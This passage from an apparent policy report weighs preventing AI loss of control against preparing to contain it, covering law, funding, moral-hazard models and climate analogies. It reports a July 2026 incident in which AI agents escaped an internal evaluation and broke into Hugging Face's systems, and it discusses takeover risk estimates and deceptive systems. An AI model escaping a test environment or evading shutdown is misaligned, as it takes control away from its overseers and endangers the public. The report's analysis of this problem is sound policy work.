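Some of this could help a response, since a legislator who already understands how a shutdown would work may write a better emergency law than one who learns about it during a blackout. But a briefing in Washington does not find or stop copies of an escaped system. OpenAI told Curi that it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, without treating them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders therefore know little about how often either company rehearses containment, and the political planning may just be the part people were willing to discuss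 with a reporter.

### What the law requires of developers

The leading American developers are, or soon will be, subject to four sets of rules, as well as a voluntary federal scheme. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules with fines since August 2026.

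| Provision | Where it applies | Main function | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York | Prevention | The developer decides how much risk is acceptable |
| Annual independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Prevention | An audit checks a company's practices and does not limit its models' abilities |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California | Both | Someone has to notice the problem and speak up |
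| Government access up to 30 days before release | United States, voluntary | Prevention | A model can already be running inside the company |
| Power to evaluate a model and restrict its sale | European Union | Prevention, or response if the model is already on sale | Copies outside the provider's control |
| Report serious incidents | California, New York, European Union | Response | What the authority does with the report |

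Most of these provisions serve prevention, mainly by requiring companies to disclose information. SB 53's safety framework also covers response, because the developer must describe how it would identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but the developer writes that plan itself.

The reporting deadlines are long for an emergency. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours. If the deadlines had run from OpenAI's alert on 19 July 2026, a report would have been due in New York on 22 July and in California, under the ordinary deadline, on 3 August, five days after OpenAI had shut down the last version of the model. A company may report sooner, and OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so. But a 15-day deadline mainly helps officials learn from incidents that are over. *A proposal for an incident regime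 that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends a 24-hour limit for every incident, so that a government agency can coordinate emergency containment if needed.

Under these provisions, a company may train a model as capable as it likes if it publishes its framework, passes its audit, reports its incidents and gives officials their 30 days. Penalties vary widely. The fine for a first violation in New York is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

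The federal scheme has come closest to a limit. Although Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for reviewing models, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. Even so, officials held back particular models temporarily and set no general limit on what anyone may build.

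European law has a different gap. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover internal testing because it exempts research. The agents that escaped in July did so during an internal test.

A real cap would look more like ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a campaign group's draft, not law, that would ban developing or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Weaker measures have also met opposition in the United States. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of asking for regulation while paying lobbyists to stop it. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it is working on safeguards that governments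 do not yet require, including a policy, still missing in September, for reporting serious incidents to the public.

### What governments and foundations spend

Britain has published the clearest figures. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out £415 million of security spending in October. Of this, £120 million goes to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release and funds outside research. Biosecurity gets £165 million, and the remaining £130 million goes to two cyber defence programmes, one of which will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

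The American counterpart is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests commercial models for the US government, has about $11 million this fiscal year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a request to raise that to $28 million in fiscal 2027, even though the request for CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would cut laboratory funding by 14 percent. The $28 million would still be about a sixth of the extra money for the British institute, which *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) converts to $161 million. The British figure is not stated as a yearly amount, however.

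Congress has not settled CAISI's legal basis or funding. A House committee advanced a bill in June that would provide a legal basis and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes science budgets as still under negotiation, with temporary funding due to run out on 11 December.

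The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has by far the most to give of any private funder. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025 percent of its year-end assets. Its giving has since grown, and Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says it is finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, so it includes alignment research, which is prevention, as well as work on child development unrelated to rogue AI. The foundation also plans to spend $25 billion across resilience and disease research in the years ahead, but Zaremba does not say how it will divide the money.

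| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | £120 million extra | AI Security Institute | Prevention |
| UK government | £295 million | Biosecurity and cyber defence | Resilience |
| US government | $11 million a year, with $28 million requested | CAISI | Prevention |
| UK-led Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Alignment research | Prevention |
| Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Redwood Research | Mostly prevention |
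| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million, being finalised | Four areas of "AI resilience" | Both |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Cyber defence for essential services | Resilience |

OpenAI's own $1 billion is the largest sum here. It will provide AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, starting in the United States (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). The Alignment Project pools money from the British government, OpenAI, Microsoft and others (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

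The $36 million grant went to a team that works on both prevention and response. Redwood Research develops methods for controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and OpenAI also brought it in to investigate July's break-in. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers every charitable cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. If their share prices disappoint, the money for checking on these companies could shrink too.

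In these figures, resilience gets more money than prevention, but most of the resilience money is for defences against hackers and disease. Some of those defences would also hinder a rogue AI, but none of the money in the table is set aside for finding an escaped AI system and shutting it down. There is no public figure for what governments spend on that, or for what AI companies spend on containment or on safety as a whole. Since the companies employ many of the people who do this work, including their spending could easily change which side looks better funded.

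### What climate finance can and cannot show

The estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation is for 2021, and it covers only the money that rich countries provide or raise for developing ones. In *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013–2022* (2024), the OECD put the share for 2022 at 28 percent, or $32.4 billion out of $115.9 billion. Another 60 percent went to cutting emissions, and 12 percent went to projects that did both.

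The share is far lower when private investment and domestic spending are included. The Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2023* counted both and found that adaptation received about 5 percent. Much of the gap arises because investors can earn a return on a solar farm but seldom on a sea wall. AI may follow the same pattern, because a company can sell a model that behaves better but gains no customers by rehearsing how to shut it down.

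The split of Britain's £415 million also depends on what counts as adaptation. Adaptation gets 71 percent if testing is treated as the equivalent of cutting emissions and everything else as adaptation, but it gets nothing if only work dedicated to containing rogue AI counts. The 28 percent figure isn't a target for AI policy to copy either, because it resulted from many separate decisions by donors and investors, and nobody worked it out as the best division.

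### What looks cheapest to improve next

On the response side, the best candidate for more effort is legal authority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 60 percent chance of detecting an escape in time, a 20 percent chance of then getting a lawful shutdown order in time, and a 50 percent chance that the shutdown works. It needs all three, so it succeeds in 6 percent of cases. A law that raised the chance of getting the order in time to 60 percent would triple the success rate to 18 percent. Better equipment that raised the chance of the shutdown working to 60 percent would add 1.2 percentage points before the law passed, or 3.6 points afterwards.

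Such a law would take little effort to draft, as would a 24-hour reporting rule and an agreed threshold for calling the government. Some international preparation doesn't need a treaty. Chatham House suggests that the UN's technology office could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Companies that already run exercises could invite officials and rehearse a shutdown with them.

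The cheapest prevention steps build on what already exists. Other states could copy Illinois's audit requirement, and auditors could check whether test environments are sealed off, which would have been useful before July. Congress could also grant CAISI's request for a $17 million increase, which is less than half of what Coefficient Giving gave Redwood. A cap on capability would cost the public budget little, but it would need far more political support than any of these steps. Someone who thinks only a halt can prevent catastrophe will consider the smaller steps a poor substitute, however little they cost.

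The judgement about legal authority is fairly firm, because Colgan and colleagues found the gap in the United States and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found one in Britain. It is less certain how much closing the gap would help, because nobody has tested these powers against a capable AI, and they would achieve little if most crises turned out to be fast.

The evidence that response as a whole is shorter of effort than prevention is much weaker. The RAND and British reviews set out to examine preparedness, so they were bound to find most of their gaps there, and an equally careful review of prevention might find just as many. Spending figures cannot settle the question either, because the largest budgets are private and funders use "resilience" for both prevention and response. Climate donors label each project as cutting emissions, adapting, or both. If AI funders labelled their grants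 similarly, with a separate label for containing an escaped system, the figures would at least show which side was short of money.

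## Arguments on whether readiness weakens support for prevention

A law on emergency shutdowns would be easy to draft, but it could still do more harm than good if it made limits on AI development less likely. Voters might worry less once they hear that the government has a plan. Developers and governments might take more risks because they expect someone else to contain the results. Emergency teams might stop small accidents so well that nobody becomes alarmed enough to demand limits. Strictly, only the extra risk-taking is moral hazard, though people sometimes use the term for all three effects.

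### When voters hear that there is a plan

How safe people feel depends on what they believe about a response plan, which may have little to do with whether it works. A government that published unrehearsed procedures could reassure voters as much as one with a trained team, without making them any safer. Legislators may also worry less about prevention, or use the plan as a reason to delay it. For example, a legislator who has voted for an emergency powers bill can tell constituents that Congress has dealt with rogue AI, and put off a more difficult bill on licensing.

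Preparing a response could also increase support for prevention, because the announcement of a plan may be the first sign to some people that officials take the danger seriously. And a plan that few voters have heard of can't reassure most of them. Which reaction is more common is an empirical question.

### An island with dikes and a stockpile

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) uses an imaginary island to show that a government can neglect prevention even when none of its officials is reckless. Every flood on the island does the same damage. Without dikes, a flood comes every other year. Dikes 6 feet tall reduce that to one year in 6, and dikes 15 feet tall to one year in 11.

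The islanders can also store food in dry years to eat in flood years. If floods come every other year, they must save each pound they eat in a flood year from a single dry year. If floods come every six years, they can save a fifth of a pound in each of the five dry years. Higher dikes make floods rarer, so the islanders need to set aside less food each dry year.

Suppose the island produces 100 units of food a year and a flood destroys 60. These amounts, and the dike costs below, are invented.

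| Dikes | Floods | Yearly cost of dikes | Stored in each dry year | Left to eat each year, flood or no flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every 2 years | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 6 feet | Every 6 years | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| 15 feet | Every 11 years | 12 | 5.5 | 82.5 |

The 6-foot dikes are the best of these choices. But suppose that separate offices run the dikes and the stockpile, and that the dike office assumes the islanders will always need to store 10 units of food in each dry year. Its staff notice that people eat 85 units whether or not there is a flood. Floods therefore seem harmless to them, and they expect that removing the dikes would save 5 units and let everyone eat 90. But without the dikes, floods come every other year, the islanders have to store 30 units in each dry year, and everyone eats 70. The staff overlooked the main benefit of the dikes, which was to reduce the amount of food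 the islanders had to store.

Ihori and McGuire prove that such an office would want to keep lowering the dikes, whatever their height, until none were left. A planner who counted the savings would keep building until the last dollar spent on dikes reduced the average yearly loss by a dollar. Ihori and McGuire call the office's mistake self-inflicted moral hazard, because it happens when one part of the government lacks information that another part has, and nobody is pushing costs onto anyone else.

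The proof assumes that the government is risk-averse, has a fixed income and knows exactly how much each dike reduces flooding. It also assumes that each extra foot of dike helps less than the one before, that stored food never spoils, and that the islanders store only what they will eat in the next flood. Most importantly, it assumes that the stockpile covers the loss so completely that a flood year is no worse than a dry one, which is why the dikes look pointless. Ihori and McGuire argue that the problem remains when storing more food gets steadily harder. But flood years could then still be worse than dry ones, which would give the dike office some reason to build. It is therefore safer to predict that the dikes will be too low than that there will be none.

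The remedy is for a central planner to coordinate the two offices, either by setting both budgets or by telling the dike office to count lower stockpile spending as a benefit of its work. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, the published version of the paper, attributes the problem to governments "ruled by myopic bureaucracies", which suggests that better-informed governments could avoid it.

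In AI policy, a licensing office could make the same mistake if its staff thought an emergency agency had made accidents harmless. No agency could honestly promise that, because response to a capable AI is unreliable and no stockpile can protect against extinction. The greater danger is therefore that the office would cut prevention because it wrongly believed the response offered full protection, and would gain nothing from the response.

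Ihori and McGuire also conclude that governments focus too much on insurance and too little on lowering risks. They derive this from their model, without surveying any budgets. Research on rogue AI seems to have the opposite imbalance, since Gruetzemacher found very little work on what to do after an escape.

### Relying on someone else's emergency team

Companies have a more ordinary reason to take risks, because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a company can spend $50 million on extra testing that lowers the chance of an escape from 4 to 2 percent (these numbers are invented). An escape would do $100 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $4 billion in fines, claims and lost business. The testing would save the company $80 million on average, which is more than it costs, so the company does it.

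Now the government sets up a team that halves the damage from any escape, including the company's share. Testing then saves the company only $40 million, so it stops testing. Society's expected loss stays at $2 billion (2 percent of $100 billion before, 4 percent of $50 billion after), and taxpayers have also paid for the team. If the company had to pay $2 billion by law whenever the team had to act, testing would again save it $80 million, and it would resume testing. A government that builds response capacity therefore has good reason to pass a liability rule at the same time.

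Countries can rely on one another in a similar way. Ihori and McGuire consider two allies whose spending on security protects both of them. If richer countries mind a given loss less, each ally spends less when the other spends more, because the other's spending makes it better off. One country may end up paying for everything, or one may pay for all the protection and the other for all the insurance. In either case, total spending is too low. Ihori and McGuire see something like this division between the United States, whose forces mainly deter attacks on Japan, and Japan, whose own forces would limit the damage if deterrence failed. By the same logic, if the United States could shut down a rogue AI anywhere in the world, other governments might see less need to restrict their own developers.

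### Accidents as a route to a ban

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe several ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one, which they call a cultural plateau, people ban research that would make AI more capable and keep the ban in force. The public is unlikely to support a ban until it has seen AI do real harm. Safety work makes accidents rarer and milder, so it may lower the chance of a ban. If humanity needs the ban to survive, safety work could make extinction more likely. Cappelen and colleagues suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them, or near accidents, to win support for a ban.

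To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a ban would lower the risk of extinction from 20 to 5 percent, and that serious accidents would raise the chance of a ban from 10 to 40 percent. The overall risk would then be 14 percent with the accidents and 18.5 percent without them. To make up the difference, safety work that prevented the accidents would also have to lower the risk without a ban from 20 to 15 percent. The argument is therefore strongest for those who think, as MIRI does, that safety work does little against the most dangerous systems.

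In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred find the argument intuitively appealing but reject the strategy. They doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the chance of serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary, and they say Cappelen and colleagues offer no argument that it is.

They also doubt that it would work. Cappelen and colleagues admit that accidents are unpredictable and that people dispute what they mean. If an AI system killed a few people, companies that profit from AI could blame the deaths on a technical fault they had since fixed. If an accident nearly destroyed humanity, it might come too late for a ban to help. A useful warning shot has to fall between these extremes, and deceptive systems may never provide one. Campaigners would also struggle to argue convincingly from an accident they had done nothing to prevent.

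Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about job losses to build support for a ban, because companies would find job losses harder to dismiss as a glitch and trade unions in many countries could join the campaign. They concede that this is ethically dubious too. In the short run it might mean opposing measures that soften the effects of automation, and mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian movements or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. But if fear for jobs can produce a ban, campaigners depend less on accidents, and containing accidents well would reduce their support less.

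### Preventing an accident and containing one

Unlike a prevented accident, a contained one leaves something to report, including logs, a date, perhaps a victim, and a record of what the AI did before anyone stopped it. Cappelen and colleagues' argument depends on how often accidents happen and how bad they are. Containment changes only how bad they get, so the argument applies to it in a weaker form, provided that the public finds out about the accidents.

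Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI agents escape five times over several years. An escape that does serious damage has a 10 percent chance of leading to strict limits on AI. One that a team contains and reports has a 6 percent chance, and one that the public never hears about has none. The chance of getting limits is 41 percent if all five escapes do serious damage, and 27 percent if teams contain and report them all. It falls to 6 percent if teams contain all five but report only one. In this example, secrecy reduces support more than containment does, and requiring companies to publish their near misses would restore the support lost to secrecy without letting anyone come to harm.

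Publication would not completely remove the problem, because officials might still take five contained escapes as proof that they could contain a sixth, even if no highly capable system had yet tried to escape.

Sterri and Skjelbred's ethical objection is at least as strong when an accident is already under way. A team that held back to let an escape become more alarming would knowingly allow harm, and it would risk this being an escape that nobody could reverse.

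### How readiness could strengthen prevention

Planning for a loss of control of AI makes the idea less abstract, because someone has to decide which data centres to switch off and who will sign the order. The campaigner Holly Elmore argues that a warning shot changes people's minds only if they already believe that such an event would show AI to be dangerous, can recognise it quickly, and can see an obvious next step. An emergency plan could help with all three, because writing one means listing the warning signs, assigning people to look for them and setting out what happens next. The same accident might then cause more alarm in a prepared country than in an unprepared one.

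Planning can also show that a response would fail. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation to governments in the form of a story, grew partly out of this idea. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the project thinks most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how they would succeed. Similarly, Vermeer's study of last-resort measures concluded that prevention was paramount. If an agency published the results of exercises it had failed, voters would have little reason to feel safer.

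Some limits on AI development may depend on the ability to shut systems down. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 without having to trust each other. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each side could move to seize the other's computers, and the owner would destroy them first. A later summary of the plan recommends self-destruct switches on data centres for the same reason. The ability to destroy the computers makes the slowdown easier to accept, because a country that cheated would lose its computing power. The registers, inspectors and legal powers that prevention and response both use could also outlast a change in political mood.

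As Gruetzemacher argues, resilience would make drastic shutdowns easier to authorise. It could also make a long halt easier to accept. A hospital that practises working without AI would lose less from a halt, which would ease MIRI's worry that society will depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. But its managers might also use AI for more of its work because they had a backup, which is another example of moral hazard. Regular drills would at least show them when the hospital could no longer manage without AI.

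### How much lost prevention would cancel the benefit

Readiness can be worth having even if it weakens prevention somewhat, because it also stops some crises from becoming catastrophes. Let q again be the share of dangerous crises that are fast. Suppose that response always fails without readiness, and that with readiness it still fails in every fast crisis but succeeds in 40 percent of slow ones. Of every 100 crises that get past prevention, all 100 become catastrophes without readiness, and 100q + 60(1 − q) do with it.

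Readiness still lowers the total risk unless the chance that prevention fails rises by more than

1 / [1 − 0.4(1 − q)] − 1.

The last column below assumes that prevention now fails 12 percent of the time.

| Share of crises that are fast (q) | Catastrophes per 100 crises, with readiness | Largest acceptable rise in prevention failure | Prevention could fail up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 67% | 20% of the time |
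| 0.5 | 80 | 25% | 15% of the time |
| 0.9 | 96 | 4% | 12.5% of the time |

If all crises are slow, readiness would have to cause an enormous loss of support for prevention before it made people less safe, but if nine in ten are fast, a small loss could be enough. Two people who expect the same loss of support can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and much of the disagreement about moral hazard may come from the older disagreement about how fast crises unfold.

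The acceptable rise is smaller if response already works some of the time. Suppose response now stops half of all slow crises, and readiness again cuts its failures by 40 percent. Fast crises then make up more of the remaining risk, so the acceptable rise falls to 15 percent when half of crises are fast and to 2 percent when nine in ten are.

The effect of weaker prevention also depends on which systems it lets through. In the table's middle row, readiness breaks even at a 20 percent rise in the total number of crises if all the extra crises are fast, and at a 33 percent rise if all are slow. Losing a rule that restrains the most capable systems would probably be worse than losing one that mostly catches clumsy agents.

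### What political will is worth

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who helped investigate July's break-in and co-wrote *AI 2040*, has estimated the risk of an AI takeover at different levels of political will. Greenblatt puts the risk at about 45 percent under Plan D, in which American companies race at nearly full speed and devote as little as 1 percent of their resources to safety. The latest estimate for Plan A, the verified slowdown, is about 19 percent, up from about 7 percent. Greenblatt therefore expects political will to reduce the risk by less than before, though still by a great deal.

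Going from Plan A to Plan D would raise the risk by 137 percent, twice the largest rise in the table. So if readiness alone turned a verified slowdown into a race, preparing would be a mistake even if every crisis were slow.

However, readiness is more likely to shift the odds between the plans, and Plan A is unlikely anyway. Hamamoto reports that the authors put its chance at between 3 and 15 percent. If the chance is 10 percent and Plan D happens otherwise, Greenblatt's figures give an overall risk of 42.4 percent. If readiness ruled out Plan A, the risk would rise to 45 percent, a relative increase of 6 percent. Readiness would still be worthwhile if half of crises were fast, but not if nine in ten were. Eli Lifland's estimates, 75 percent for Plan D and 28 percent for Plan A, give a relative increase of 7 percent.

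If Plan A had a 50 percent chance, losing that chance entirely would raise the risk from 32 to 45 percent, a relative increase of 41 percent. Readiness that caused this loss would do more harm than good, even if only half of crises were fast. Moral hazard is therefore more serious when support for a slowdown is strong, because there is more support to lose.

More modest slowdowns could matter too. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to spend a few months on safety, and Greenblatt puts the takeover risk in that scenario at about 20 percent. If this figure is comparable with the one for Plan A, Plan C could bring nearly all of Plan A's benefit with far less political will. Suppose some kind of slowdown has a 40 percent chance of happening and would reduce the risk to 20 percent. Losing that chance completely would raise the overall risk by 29 percent, slightly more than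 readiness could offset if half of crises were fast. But the estimates for Plans A and C may rest on different assumptions about how well companies and governments carry out each plan.

All of these numbers are personal judgements. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise values, and estimates for Plan C range from Greenblatt's 20 percent to about 70 percent. The numbers are useful mainly for showing that, in a world where many crises are slow, readiness would do net harm only if it destroyed a large part of the political support for a slowdown.

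### The reaction to the July 2026 break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face is a partial test of whether a contained accident can still cause alarm. Several prominent calls for restrictions followed it. Hamamoto lists *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from late July in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the automation of AI research. On 5 August the AI Futures Project proposed possible US rules, including a temporary pause on improving the most capable models and a requirement that companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

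Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10 percent would slow the race significantly.

The timing does not show that the break-in caused these demands. Hamamoto doesn't connect them, and the campaign for a slowdown had already begun when *AI 2040* came out on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Its supporters did use the incident. The careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed Kokotajlo for its podcast in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which has a chapter headed "The Hugging Face hack demonstrates real-world loss of control". Kapoor and Narayanan drew the calmer lesson that change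 was still gradual.

The demands had not produced a general limit on AI capabilities by early December. Even in October, executives at the leading companies expected Congress to act only after a catastrophe. The incident probably increased the pressure for restrictions, but not enough to change what companies may build. One incident is not enough to tell whether a more destructive attack would have moved Congress, as Cappelen and colleagues' argument implies.

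The public heard about this accident partly because containment came late. If OpenAI's staff had stopped the evaluation for good after the alert of 27 June, the agents would not have broken into Hugging Face two weeks later, and no outside company would have had a break-in to disclose. The escape would then have caused no alarm unless OpenAI had chosen to publish what its agents had already done.

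## What other hazards show about readiness and political support

A single break-in cannot show whether readiness makes people care less about prevention. Climate policy offers more evidence, because researchers have repeatedly tested whether news of a remedy weakens support for cutting emissions. Records of natural disasters also show what voters reward and how governments spend after real damage. Most of this evidence is about voters, but the choices of companies and governments may matter more for AI.

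### Solar geoengineering and support for cutting emissions

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, for instance with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Like an emergency response to rogue AI, it would limit the damage without removing the cause. For decades many climate scientists avoided the subject because they feared it would distract people from cutting emissions.

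In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) tested this fear on 2,509 US residents in April 2024. All participants read a short explanation of global warming. The researchers then randomly assigned them to read nothing more, a message about cutting emissions, a message about solar geoengineering that included its risks, or both messages. Everyone then rated eight climate policies, such as a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards.

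No message changed average support by a statistically significant amount. People who read both messages supported the policies 0.053 standard deviations more than people who read neither. A shift of that size would move about 2 people in 100 across the midpoint of a scale. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect could range from a fall of about 0.01 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.12.

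The geoengineering message did change people's beliefs. They agreed more (by 0.195 standard deviations) that failing to cut emissions now would mean relying later on unproven and harmful technologies, and they were less confident (by 0.144 standard deviations) that technology could solve the problem without large cuts. An emergency measure that sounds dangerous can apparently serve as an argument for prevention.

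*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) measured what people did as well as their survey answers, because ticking a box online takes little effort. Its 2,284 US participants could donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities, or click through to climate petitions. Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on either, and a further statistical test suggested that any effect was too small to matter. Merk and Wagner tested about 340,000 Facebook users and also covered carbon removal. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), sensible descriptions produced neither moral hazard nor its opposite, though extreme ones could produce either.

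Earlier experiments, which Antoan and colleagues review, gave conflicting results. Raimi and colleagues found that Americans became less supportive of emissions cuts after reading a highly optimistic account in which geoengineering left little more to do, but not after reading a more moderate one. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that learning about carbon removal could reduce support by making climate change seem less threatening. In Germany, people who learned about solar geoengineering became willing to pay more to offset their own emissions. This result is less reliable because the analysis adjusted for answers people gave after reading the message, which can undo the benefit of random assignment.

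The pattern suggests that the main danger is overselling readiness. A minister who promises that an emergency team can contain any escaped AI would be repeating the optimistic message in Raimi's experiment. It would be less risky to say that the team could probably stop a clumsy agent but would probably fail against a much more capable one.

### When people learn about adaptation

An AI emergency plan sounds more like a fire brigade and might reassure people more than spraying sulphur compounds into the sky, which sounds alarming. In that respect, AI emergency planning is closer to climate adaptation, such as building sea walls.

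Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology, which said that it improved efficiency, reduced emissions, or protected farms against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than other moderates did, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment, about air conditioning in municipal buildings, did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment found evidence that reading about adaptation reduces support for cutting emissions.

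The subsidy in the first experiment was for the irrigation technology itself, so support for the subsidy is a poor measure of support for prevention. The rise in concern about climate change is more relevant, but it appeared in one political group and then failed to reappear, so it may be due to chance.

*Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* combines surveys of 27,910 people in nine European countries and reports support for both mitigation and adaptation, so people can evidently want both at once. The surveys cannot show whether hearing about one changes how much people want the other, because nobody controlled what respondents had heard.

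### What voters reward after a disaster

Voting in an election has more at stake than answering a questionnaire. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in nearly every US county from 1988 to 2004. It measured how a county's vote changed as spending there changed, which removes the effect of lasting differences between counties.

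Voters rewarded spending on relief after a disaster. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, while spending on preparedness brought no measurable gain. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, and not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris.

Preparedness spending nonetheless saved far more than it cost. Spending 1 percent more on it cost about $6.7 million and later reduced damage by about $49.4 million in a single election cycle, so each dollar saved $7.37. Healy and Malhotra estimate that the total saving per dollar is about $15 once they include later years, discount those benefits and allow for the protection to wear out. If that return held for new projects, another $1 per American, or about $291 million, would bring a net gain of around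 $4 billion. The real gain would probably be smaller, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

Healy and Malhotra's definition of "preparedness" includes flood protection as well as training and emergency planning, so the $15 figure does not measure the value of readiness alone. When they looked separately at spending meant to improve the response, such as training for first responders, they found no clear effect on damage. That estimate was imprecise, and it counted only damage to property and crops, so it would not reflect any lives saved.

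The voters' bias works against everything a government pays for in advance, including readiness. A licensing office and an emergency team would both cost money for years before they averted anything, and neither would pay voters directly. The voting results therefore do not favour either prevention or readiness over the other. They suggest that both may lose funding to compensation paid after a disaster, which would be useless if the disaster were irreversible. They also suggest that a minister might get little credit for visiting a trained emergency team that had never been needed.

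However, politicians may be misreading the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters value the two about equally, while legislators typically assume that voters prefer relief. This finding is compatible with the evidence from past elections if people value preparedness when asked about it but do not think about it when they vote. In that case, a politician who campaigned on readiness might gain more votes than past elections suggest.

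Healy and Malhotra also found a reason to doubt that accidents will bring about prevention. When disaster damage in a county rose by 1 percent, relief spending there rose by about 0.07 percent, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research suggesting that people oppose such spending because they know little about its benefits, rather than because they have never lived through a disaster.

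This is only weak evidence against the idea that a damaging AI accident could lead to strict limits. Floods are familiar and local, and a grant to one county is a much smaller step than a national law. A first serious escape by an AI system would be new to everyone at once.

### How governments and companies might react

Experiments on the public would not detect a change in what officials and executives do. Gernot Wagner, who ran the Facebook experiment with Merk, told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion matters "a lot less than what vested interests want". An AI company that opposed a licensing law could cite the government's emergency team as proof that the law was unnecessary, even if voters had not heard of the team.

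Many governments' long-term climate targets rely heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air later, while their near-term targets remain too weak. This could reflect moral hazard, but a government that found emissions cuts too expensive might have set the same weak targets anyway and added carbon removal to make them look better. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what the targets would have been if carbon removal had never been an option, which no experiment can show.

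Belief in moral hazard can also influence policy when the effect is absent. Antoan and colleagues describe games by Andrews and colleagues in which players could earn real money. Players who had to make policy decisions expected others to relax if geoengineering was available, which made them less willing to deploy it, but the other players did not relax. Officials could likewise decide not to write emergency plans because they wrongly assume the plans would make the public complacent.

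### A remedy that failed its tests

Ocean iron fertilisation means adding iron to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Its critics made much the same objection as critics of AI emergency planning. They warned that even safe field trials would be a step on a slippery slope and create moral hazard, according to *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* in Issues in Science and Technology.

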